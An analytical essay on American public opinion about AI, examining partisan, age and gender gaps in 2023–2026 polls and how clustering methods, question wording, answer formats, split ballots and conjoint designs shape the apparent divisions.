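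How people answer a question about what the government has done on AI depends partly on who is in government. Democrats who dislike President Trump have a reason to answer "too little" whatever they think of AI, and Republicans have a reason to defend the current amount. *Trump and AI*, which reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, shows how much this can matter. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation. On Trump's handling of AI policy, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved. The gap between the parties was 7 points on the first question and 36 on the second, though the same people answered both on the same day. Even so, 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, while none were unsure about his performance as president.

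The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* compares AI with other issues using a question about whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have handled each one better. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey; on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76 points. AI regulation is less polarised than the other issues, as the centre says, but a 65-point gap is still very large, and nearly three times the gap on whether there is enough regulation.

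Trust in governments follows the same pattern. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults reported by Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans' greater trust in the US therefore does not reflect more faith in regulators generally. Majorities of both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

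Confidence in the authorities is low overall. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web. The figure was 47% for the March 2025 question about trusting "the U.S.", but the wording was different, so the 20-point rise may not be real. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

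Neither party has a secure advantage on the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in the same month gave Republicans a small lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from that month, gave Democrats a significant one. When four in ten people trust neither party, how a pollster treats this group can probably determine which party leads.

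### AI companies

Opinion of AI companies is the only area in which a repeated survey shows Republicans and Democrats moving apart. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known American brands by reputation, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap also widened in the same direction for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of 1 point, so people may be judging individual companies rather than the industry.

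The Washington Times attributes the change to Democrats souring on AI companies and Republicans warming to them, and claims that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of the companies. The figures in the same article don't support that claim. A gap between two scores doesn't show how low either one is, and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

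A company's reputation score is also different from trust in its leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 24% of adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. A party gap in OpenAI's reputation can therefore exist among people who mostly distrust the industry.

### Are the parties dividing?

The table includes only questions that a pollster repeated. Each cell gives the party with the higher figure and its lead in points.

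| Question | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop) | Republicans +13 (2023) | Democrats +1 (2025) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats +7 (spring 2026) | Democrats +5 (summer 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats +24 (spring 2026) | Democrats +22 (summer 2026) |
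| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats +18 (spring 2026) | Democrats +15 (summer 2026) |
| Reputation of OpenAI (The Washington Times) | Republicans +1 (2024) | Republicans +12 (2026) |

Up to July 2026, there was no sign that the parties were moving apart in their general concern about AI or in their support for regulation. One poll found a 1-point gap between the parties and another found a 24-point gap, mostly because they asked different questions. The best evidence for this is that a single survey found a small gap on safety and a large one on Trump's AI policy.

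The Annenberg data could still have missed a modest change, and four months is a short time for the gap to shift. Each wave included about 600 Democrats and 500 Republicans. With different respondents in each wave, the gap would have to change by up to 10 points to stand out from sampling error. Most of the respondents were the same people, so a somewhat smaller change would be detectable.

A real split may have opened since then. The YouGov and AP-NORC polls followed a month in which the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one, which gave partisans a new reason to disagree about the pace of AI. Repeating the Annenberg or Pew question could test whether the split has grown, which polls asking a question for the first time cannot do because they have no earlier results for comparison.

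Pew's series also shows that the size of a gap is not enough to describe a trend, because the gap can change direction. Democrats went from being much less concerned than Republicans to slightly more concerned. If these trends continue, a new gap will open with Democrats as the more concerned party, and the similar levels of concern around 2025 will have been temporary.

Opposition to data centres, by contrast, rose in both parties between the two Annenberg waves, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Among people interviewed both times, it rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). A rise in both parties does not mean that they agree about AI's environmental effects. In the summer Annenberg wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment. Labow names minimising environmental harm as one of the priorities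 on which the parties diverge, along with competition with other countries. Yet in September 2026, PBS News covered a poll showing growing concern about AI's environmental effects under the headline *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

### Age, sex, experience and country

Americans' general expectations about AI differ more by age than by party. The next table shows the gaps between groups, in percentage points, in the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. A positive number means the group named first was more critical of AI or more in favour of regulation. Heavy users are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

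| Answer | Democrats minus Republicans | Ages 18–29 minus 65+ | Non-users minus heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative impact on the US | 5 | 17 | 25 |
| Too little regulation | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Oppose local data centres | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Negative impact on jobs | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Negative impact on the environment | 21 | 32 | 8 |
| Negative impact on children's online safety | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Negative impact on privacy | 9 | 8 | −1 |

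Party matters most on regulation, where age makes almost no difference. On AI's overall impact, both age and experience using AI matter more than party. The figures don't show that using AI makes people more hopeful, since people who expect the worst from it may avoid it. Some of the 32-point age gap on the environment arises because 23% of over-65s had no view, compared with 5% of under-30s. Leaving out people with no view reduces the gap to about 25 points.

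Young people use AI a lot but have become more pessimistic about it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that their excitement has dropped. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 put the risk to society in the top two categories, compared with 44.1% of those over 65. This 13-point gap was several times the gap between the parties.

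The direction of the age gap is less certain than it seems. In Pulse, Rethink Priorities found that older adults, especially those over 65, agreed more with statements about the dangers of AI and were more opposed to accelerating its development. The interviews took place in early 2025, and young people have become more worried since. Older people may also be more willing to agree that AI is dangerous in principle, while younger people may expect it to affect their own careers.

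Women tend to be somewhat more worried about AI than men. Eom and colleagues found that 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories. The gender gap was much larger on whether industry should fund AI research, which 60.0% of men and 45.1% of women supported. The parties differed by only 4 points on that question.

Countries can differ more than American parties do. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The US figure that June was 50%, and both parties were about 16 points above the median. The median doesn't measure divisions within countries, and the parties in some of them may be further apart than Democrats and Republicans.

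### Grouping people by their beliefs

All the comparisons so far use groups defined in advance. Researchers can instead group people by their answers, as Young and colleagues did, which could reveal a division over AI that cuts across party, age and sex.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians that YouGov ran in November 2023. The survey asked about concrete economic effects, such as whether AI would replace or complement workers, raise or lower wages, and increase or decrease hiring (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). It also asked about consumer prices and product quality (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

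They then used latent class analysis. The method assumes that everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of classes that the researcher cannot observe directly. Each class has a size and a typical pattern of answers. Within a class, a person's answer to one question is assumed to say nothing more about their answer to the next. The probability of any complete set of answers is then:

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(answer to question j | class k)

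πₖ is the share of people in class k, and the product runs over all the questions. Suppose there are two questions and two classes. Class 1 contains 60% of people, of whom 20% say AI will replace workers and 30% say it will lower wages. Class 2 contains the other 40%, and the figures are 90% and 80%. A respondent who expects both effects could come from either class:

Class 1: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036

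Class 2: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288

The probability that this person belongs to class 2 is 0.288 / (0.036 + 0.288), or 89%.

The researcher doesn't initially know the class sizes or the answer patterns. A computer guesses both and calculates each respondent's probability of belonging to each class. It then recalculates the sizes and patterns, counting each respondent toward each class in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The researcher runs the procedure with different numbers of classes, compares the results, and names the classes in the version they choose.

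Borwein and colleagues divide people into four groups by what they expect of AI. "Complementers" see it as a tool that makes workers more capable, while "Substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Magistro reports that Substituters were more likely to favour immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. According to Borwein and colleagues, such beliefs predict support for delaying job losses over helping workers adapt, and they already divide voters along party lines.

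This can be consistent with the small party gaps in general concern, because two people can be equally concerned about AI and disagree about whether it replaces workers. Party may therefore be related to how people think AI will affect the economy even where it is unrelated to how much they worry. The survey is three years old and predates the fall in Republican concern and the rise in Democratic concern. Magistro and two of her co-authors have begun a two-year project to track how the beliefs change. The study does not cover existential risk, so it cannot show whether people who fear extinction form a separate class.

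### The Seismic segmentation

Trippenbach and colleagues describe how the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, used a survey to sort the public into groups. In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It wanted to find people who might act on their concerns, for instance by signing a petition.

Respondents answered fifteen questions, each showing two opposed statements with a slider between them. The analysts rescaled every question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that questions with more spread-out answers would not count for more. They weighted respondents to match their country's population and counted each country equally.

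The next step was principal component analysis, which combines questions whose answers tend to go together. The first component is the weighted combination of the fifteen answers on which people differ most. Each later component is the combination on which they differ most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If people who expect AI to damage the economy also tend to want it regulated, both questions will contribute to the same component. This prevents five similar questions from having five times the influence of one. In the Seismic data, the first three components captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

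The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats respondents as points in space and assumes that they come from several overlapping clouds, each shaped like a multidimensional bell curve. The computer estimates each person's probability of belonging to each cloud, adjusts the clouds' positions, sizes and shapes, and repeats both steps. Latent class analysis uses the same procedure, but on separate answers instead of positions in space.

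To decide how many clouds to use, the analysts relied on the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

L measures how well the model fits, k is the number of quantities it has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so an extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity. This led to twenty segments, and each respondent went into the most probable one. The foundation picked out five segments whose members tended to take civic action and either were particularly concerned about AI or had jobs exposed to it.

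Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, but they are very worried about their jobs. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, feel less personally exposed, and worry about society as a whole; 60% of them think AI needs more regulation. The two groups are concerned about AI for different reasons, which a single question about worry would not reveal. Knowing those reasons helps campaigners decide what to say to each group.

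The segmentation is less useful for judging how divided the public is. The foundation deliberately chose polarising questions, and the same respondents would have looked closer together if asked questions on which most people agree. It also selected the five segments for their potential as activists, so the segments do not describe the range of opinion. Finally, assigning people to their most probable segment hides uncertainty about where they belong. Someone with a 35% chance of belonging to one segment and a 30% chance of belonging to another counts entirely as a member of the first.

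### Why clustering always returns groups

Like the algorithm that Young and colleagues used, these methods can produce groups even when opinion has a single peak. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve, with no separate groups. An algorithm set to find two groups will cut the curve in half. The averages of the halves will be 1.6 standard deviations apart, or about 2.6 if an analyst divides by the spread within each half. The larger figure is more than ten times the party gap that Zhang and Dafoe found in support for developing AI, which was a fifth of a standard deviation.

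Using the data to choose the number of groups helps less than one might expect. In principle, the Bayesian information criterion can select a single group, but in latent class analysis a single class means that answers to different questions are unrelated, which is almost never true of opinions about AI. In Pulse, for example, people who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others. Answers will be related in this way even if people simply range from optimistic to pessimistic, and the analysis will represent that range as a series of classes, such as optimists, moderates and pessimists.

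Gaussian mixtures have a similar weakness. Slider answers pile up at the ends and in the middle, so they rarely form a bell curve even when there is only one group. The model can fit a skewed group only by adding more Gaussian components. A sample of 10,000 respondents provides enough data to justify many components, so some of the twenty Seismic segments may be parts of a single group with irregularly distributed answers.

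The number of groups also varies between studies. Borwein and colleagues found four, Seismic found twenty, and a study of Californians described by Tech Policy Press found five, ranging from "Market Optimists" to alarmed populists. The studies asked different people different questions, so their counts needn't agree, and none of them establishes how many groups the public divides into.

Classes that differ in kind are better evidence of real groups than classes that differ only in degree. A continuous range of opinion would produce classes that differ in degree, with one more pessimistic than another on every question. It is harder to explain skeptics this way, because they doubt that AI will do much and so are not halfway between people who expect it to help workers and people who expect it to replace them. Even then, a distinct way of thinking becomes a camp only if few people fall between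 it and the others. Analysts can check this by reporting how certain each person's class assignment is.

Researchers can also check whether people stay in the same group. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact and 0.55 on data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the movement comes from careless answering and some from real change. A segmentation built on such answers would probably put many people in different groups four months later.

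## How wording, answer formats and trade-offs change the result

Polls disagree partly because their questions differ. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 9% expected more good. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that April, 48% did. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options in which the good outweighed the harm. The two also recruited respondents differently, so it is unclear how much of the 39-point difference is due to wording.

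A wording change that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount changes the average but not the gap between groups. A wording change that shifts Democrats' answers more than Republicans' can create a gap or hide one.

### Agreement bias, order effects and made-up opinions

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. It could have affected the results of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and Congress should address it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show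 that they control it. Agreeing with any of these statements meant wanting more control, so agreement bias could only raise the figures. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so someone who accepts only one cannot answer accurately.

Agreement bias usually makes groups look more alike. Suppose a quarter of each party agrees with anything, and among the rest, 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans really want an off switch. The pollster will record 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85% of Democrats and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70% of Republicans, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 15. To detect the problem, the pollster can give a random half of respondents the opposite statement, that there should be no off switch. If nobody answers "not sure", 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of Democrats will agree with that. The two figures for Democrats add up to 125%, and the excess over 100% is the quarter who agree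 with anything. If people who agree with anything are more common in one party, the bias can create a gap instead. This is a real danger in opt-in surveys, because Mercer found that bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner.

The order of the answers matters too. In an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), people compared pairs of policy proposals with randomly chosen features and picked the first one 55.8% of the time. Pollsters can cancel this out by rotating the order of the answers.

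Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but it asked this after a series of questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control. In *Trump and AI*, by contrast, the question order makes a small party gap more convincing. The pollster first asked two questions about President Trump, which reminded respondents of their party loyalties, and then asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation. The parties still differed by only 7 points.

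People also make up opinions on the spot. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether Congress should give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. Probably few of them had heard of it, but 64% were in favour, 17% were against and only 20% weren't sure. Many respondents must have formed their view from the paragraph describing the office. Pew Research Center often offers "not sure" as an answer for this reason, and its researcher Eileen Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the share choosing it reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions.

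When people with no opinion make up answers that are close to random, the gap between parties looks smaller, as it does with agreement bias. But if they look for a hint in the question and find a politician's name, their answers may divide by party.

### Split-ballot tests

Comparing two polls is a poor way to measure the effect of wording. In 2023, Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, while Rethink Priorities found 70% and 21%. Since support can differ by 15 points between polls with nearly identical questions, a similar difference between polls with different wordings is weak evidence that wording caused it.

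A split-ballot test randomly assigns different wordings of a question to respondents in the same survey, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain must come from the wording.

Readers need to be able to see when a pollster has split its sample. When AP-NORC (2026) asked half its sample about America's relations with other countries in February, it printed "asked of half sample" above the results and gave the number of respondents, 544. The AI Policy Institute says it used "split-sample experiments" to test different framings, but its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full questions and results, has no such note on any question about AI. It does give the number of respondents for two background questions that only some people answered. Readers therefore can't tell whether different people saw the different framings or everyone saw all of them. If everyone saw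 all of them, some people may have repeated their earlier choice to be consistent, which would make opinion look more stable than it is.

Splitting a sample also makes the results less precise. With about 500 people in each half, chance can produce a difference of about 6 points between two wordings. A change in the party gap is much harder to detect because each half would contain only about 175 Democrats and 175 Republicans. The gap would have to change by about 15 points, or more after allowing for weighting, to be distinguishable from chance.

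### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority favoured oversight each time, which the institute presents as evidence that support survives changes in wording. But the questions also proposed different policies, such as voluntary tests for national-security risks and mandatory safety standards, so the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording.

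The party gap was much less stable than the overall result. The table shows the percentage of voters who chose or supported oversight.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78 | 82 | 77 | Democrats +5 |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69 | 74 | 62 | Democrats +12 |
| Review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68 | 76 | 64 | Democrats +12 |
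| Required review, or voluntary review | 65 | 70 | 62 | Democrats +8 |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | 62 | 67 | 61 | Democrats +6 |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests | 71 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65 | 64 | 66 | Republicans +2 |
| Support or oppose national-security testing | 59 | 56 | 65 | Republicans +9 |

Based on the survey's published margin of error, a gap between the parties has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. The two 12-point gaps are clearly different from zero, the 9-point Republican lead is borderline, and the other gaps could be due to chance. The difference between a 12-point Democratic lead and a 9-point Republican lead is too large to be due to chance.

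Democrats were more favourable whenever voters chose between two approaches, but not when they judged a single proposal. This may be because of how the questions described the Trump administration. The question on national-security testing began by saying that the federal government was already working with AI companies on such tests, and the one on a formal review process said that White House officials were considering it. Both made oversight sound like the administration's own project. The question about safety and opportunity instead attributed the case for helping companies innovate quickly to "leaders in the executive branch". Republicans may have sided with the administration each time. A split-ballot test could check this by leaving the White House out of half the questionnaires.

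The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible". It says the widest gap was 11 points, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supporting limits on exports of AI technology to adversaries such as China and Russia. But its topline results include five wider gaps. Two are the 12-point gaps in the table, and the other three, of 14, 15 and 17 points, are on questions that offered a ban.

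### What the alternative does

Support for a policy in a forced choice depends on what the pollster offers instead. The AI Policy Institute gave voters three choices about building data centres in their community:

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban them, rather than allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 63% | 49% |
| Ban them, rather than allow them with safeguards | 38% | 44% | 29% |
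| Allow them with safeguards, rather than with no AI rules | 73% | 72% | 76% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the alternative gained safeguards, but this could happen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who prefers a data centre with safeguards to a ban, and a ban to a data centre without rules, will choose the ban only when the alternative has no rules. The institute kept the wording of the ban the same, but its published questionnaire lists the ban second when the alternative has no rules and first when it has safeguards. If some people favour whichever option comes first, the fall might have been slightly larger with a constant order.

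The new alternative lowered support for a ban by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, so the gap between them hardly changed. The gap nearly disappeared in the third pairing, which left out the ban. Large majorities of both parties chose safeguards, but people who wanted no data centre at all had no way to say so. When the other option was a ban, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose safeguards.

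The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, leaves out this difference. It claims that safeguards bring "majority support", but only 47% of voters chose the data centre with safeguards over a ban. It also claims that large majorities in both parties would accept a data centre with safeguards, but those figures come from the question that didn't offer a ban.

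The alternative did change the party gap on a different ban, a temporary one on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When it was mandatory safeguards, 26% and 18% did. The gap fell from 17 points to 8, and overall support fell from 63% to 21%, so campaigners for and against a ban could each quote an accurate figure from this survey. The results fit the institute's suggestion that many voters were rejecting an absence of rules rather than demanding a ban.

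### Middle answers

A survey can understate how divided the public is if it offers a middle answer, or overstate it if it doesn't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent US surveys of opinion on AI, all of which used probability samples.

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, leaving at most 11% for any other response. The negative shares are nearly the same, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. If an analyst scores negative answers as −1, middle answers as 0 and positive answers as +1, and leaves out everyone else, the variance is 0.43 in Pew's survey and 0.94 in Quinnipiac's. By this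 measure, opinion looks more than twice as spread out in Quinnipiac's poll. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because a person can expect more good than harm and still feel equally excited and concerned.

Roser concludes that wording matters but that the overall result is consistent, since negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. That conclusion about the average is sound, but a claim about how divided Americans are would depend heavily on the poll chosen, because the ratio of negative to positive views ranges from less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll to more than five to one in Pew's.

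Pew's own ratio was about two to one in 2021. Its question that year began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so a small part of the change since then may come from the new wording. In the June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points, compared with 1 point in 2025. This suggests that the parties had started to diverge on general concern before the September 2026 polls, although a 6-point change in the gap is close to what sampling error could produce.

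### Questions about extinction

Wording matters especially in questions about extinction because few people have a settled view. In spring 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without a time limit, and 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", a total of 44%. Rethink Priorities set time limits and found that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. It also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war. Depending on the question, a writer could report that 44% or 4% of Americans took the danger seriously.

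Another problem is that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents asked how concerned they are about extinction may be rating how likely it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked instead how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. The same ambiguity affects the Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but some respondents may have meant only that extinction would be terrible.

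To agree with the 2023 statement on extinction, people have to believe that AI could cause extinction, that preventing this should be a global priority, and that the priority belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% thought other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% said people would keep AI under control, another 9% mentioned its benefits, and 3% called the idea science fiction. Some gave more than one reason.

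The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could distort differences between groups. Among objectors, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. An age gap in agreement might therefore partly reflect how much each generation worries about climate change. The number of objectors was small and people do not always know their real reasons, so the finding needs checking. A split-ballot test that drops the comparison for half the sample would measure its effect directly.

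Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause in some AI research and found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov, using three different wordings, found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% still supported a pause, so mentioning opposition can't fully explain the difference.

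In the Rethink Priorities poll, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to a federal agency for AI, but support for a pause did not differ by party. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may have imagined AI companies pausing voluntarily. If so, Republicans may have been objecting to the government's role rather than to slowing AI down, and a question about a legally enforced pause might have shown a party gap.

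### Trade-offs with China

People can call two goals important without revealing which they would give up. In its September 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked Americans to rate government goals one at a time. Slightly fewer than half called competing with China extremely or very important, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, so some people must have rated both goals that highly.

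Goddard reports that respondents to the Politico poll, 63% of whom saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead. AP-NORC had found that similar shares of each party wanted AI under human control, so the division seems to be over what people would sacrifice for safety.

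Other pollsters found voters more willing to accept this trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. But most voters in the firm's March 2025 survey also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down.

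Questions that name a vaguer downside seem to produce a larger majority for AI rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of Americans told Gallup the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Slower development is easy to accept, since most Americans already think AI is moving too fast.

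America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tried to measure the effect of the China argument by questioning the same people before and after they read it. Before reading it, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, including 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits fell after people read the argument, but only a minority favoured rapid development. The poll had no control group, so part of the shift may have come from people noticing what the pollster was testing. A more reliable study would randomly assign people to read either that limits would slow AI development or that they would let China take the lead. Comparing the effects among Democrats and Republicans would then show whether mentioning China divides the parties.

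All these questions also assume that safety rules would have some downside for America. A person who thinks the rules would help American companies, or that China would accept similar limits, can't say so.

### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. It can measure several trade-offs at once by showing how much each feature affects people's choices when the others vary too. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set quotas for age, gender and education, and preregistered their main hypotheses.

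Respondents first rated AI on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). They then read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and saw two proposals for regulating it side by side. A computer had randomly set three features of each proposal:

- its purpose, which was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation;
- who would write the rules, either governments or technology firms;
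- whether the rules would be national or international.

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred and rated each from 1 to 7. They did this three times for each area of use, or nine times in all, which produced 256,302 judgements of individual proposals.

Random assignment makes the analysis simple. Proposals that aim for safety are, on average, the same in every other way as those that aim for innovation, so if people choose them more often, the purpose must be the reason. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose:

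marginal mean of safety = chosen proposals that aim for safety / all proposals that aim for safety

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in that share when a feature switches from a baseline to another value. In this study, the AMCE of safety relative to innovation was about 12 points. Since people choose exactly half of all proposals, the marginal means must be about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. The preferences for governments over technology firms and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large.

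The 12-point effect understates how often safety won a direct contest. The computer never showed two identical proposals, so both had the same purpose in three pairs out of seven. In those pairs, one proposal wins and the other loses, so the win rate is 50% whatever people think about safety. If x is the share of wins for safety in the other four pairs out of seven:

3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × x = 56%, so x ≈ 60%

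A majority of about 60 to 40 is much smaller than Gallup's 80 to 9. The respondents came from different countries, had no "not sure" option, and were weighing safety against other features. Careless answering probably explains little of the difference, because preferences were only slightly stronger among respondents who passed a demanding attention check, which about 39% failed.

Comparing groups requires more care, because a difference between two AMCEs depends on the baseline. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that the choice of baseline can change the size, the direction and the statistical significance of an apparent difference between groups. Suppose a conjoint experiment on AI offers three policies, with these marginal means:

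| Group | Voluntary standards | Mandatory testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 55% | 60% |
| Republicans | 50% | 55% | 45% |

Democrats and Republicans choose mandatory testing equally often. But with voluntary standards as the baseline, the AMCE of testing is +20 among Democrats and +5 among Republicans, so Democrats seem to like testing more. With a pause as the baseline, it is −5 among Democrats and +10 among Republicans, so Republicans seem to like it more. These differences arise because the parties view the baselines differently. Marginal means have no baseline, so they avoid this problem. Leeper and colleagues also recommend an omnibus F-test, which checks whether letting the features' effects vary by group improves the model's fit.

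The baseline problem matters less in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment because each feature had only two values, so switching the baseline only reverses the sign of the effect. In a forced choice between two proposals, marginal means average 50% within each group, even if one group dislikes every proposal, so they can't show which group is more supportive overall. The ratings can show this, and even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

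People who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those who thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, also preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who chose the midpoint of these scales, which makes the public look more divided than it is. They also did not randomly assign people's views of the risk, so the result doesn't show that alarming someone about AI would make them want more regulation.

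People on the left and right differed little on any of the three features. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer governments to technology firms, but found only limited support for this. They defined left and right by answers to three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined all seven countries. Democrats and Republicans could therefore still disagree in the United States, where party loyalty involves much more than economics.

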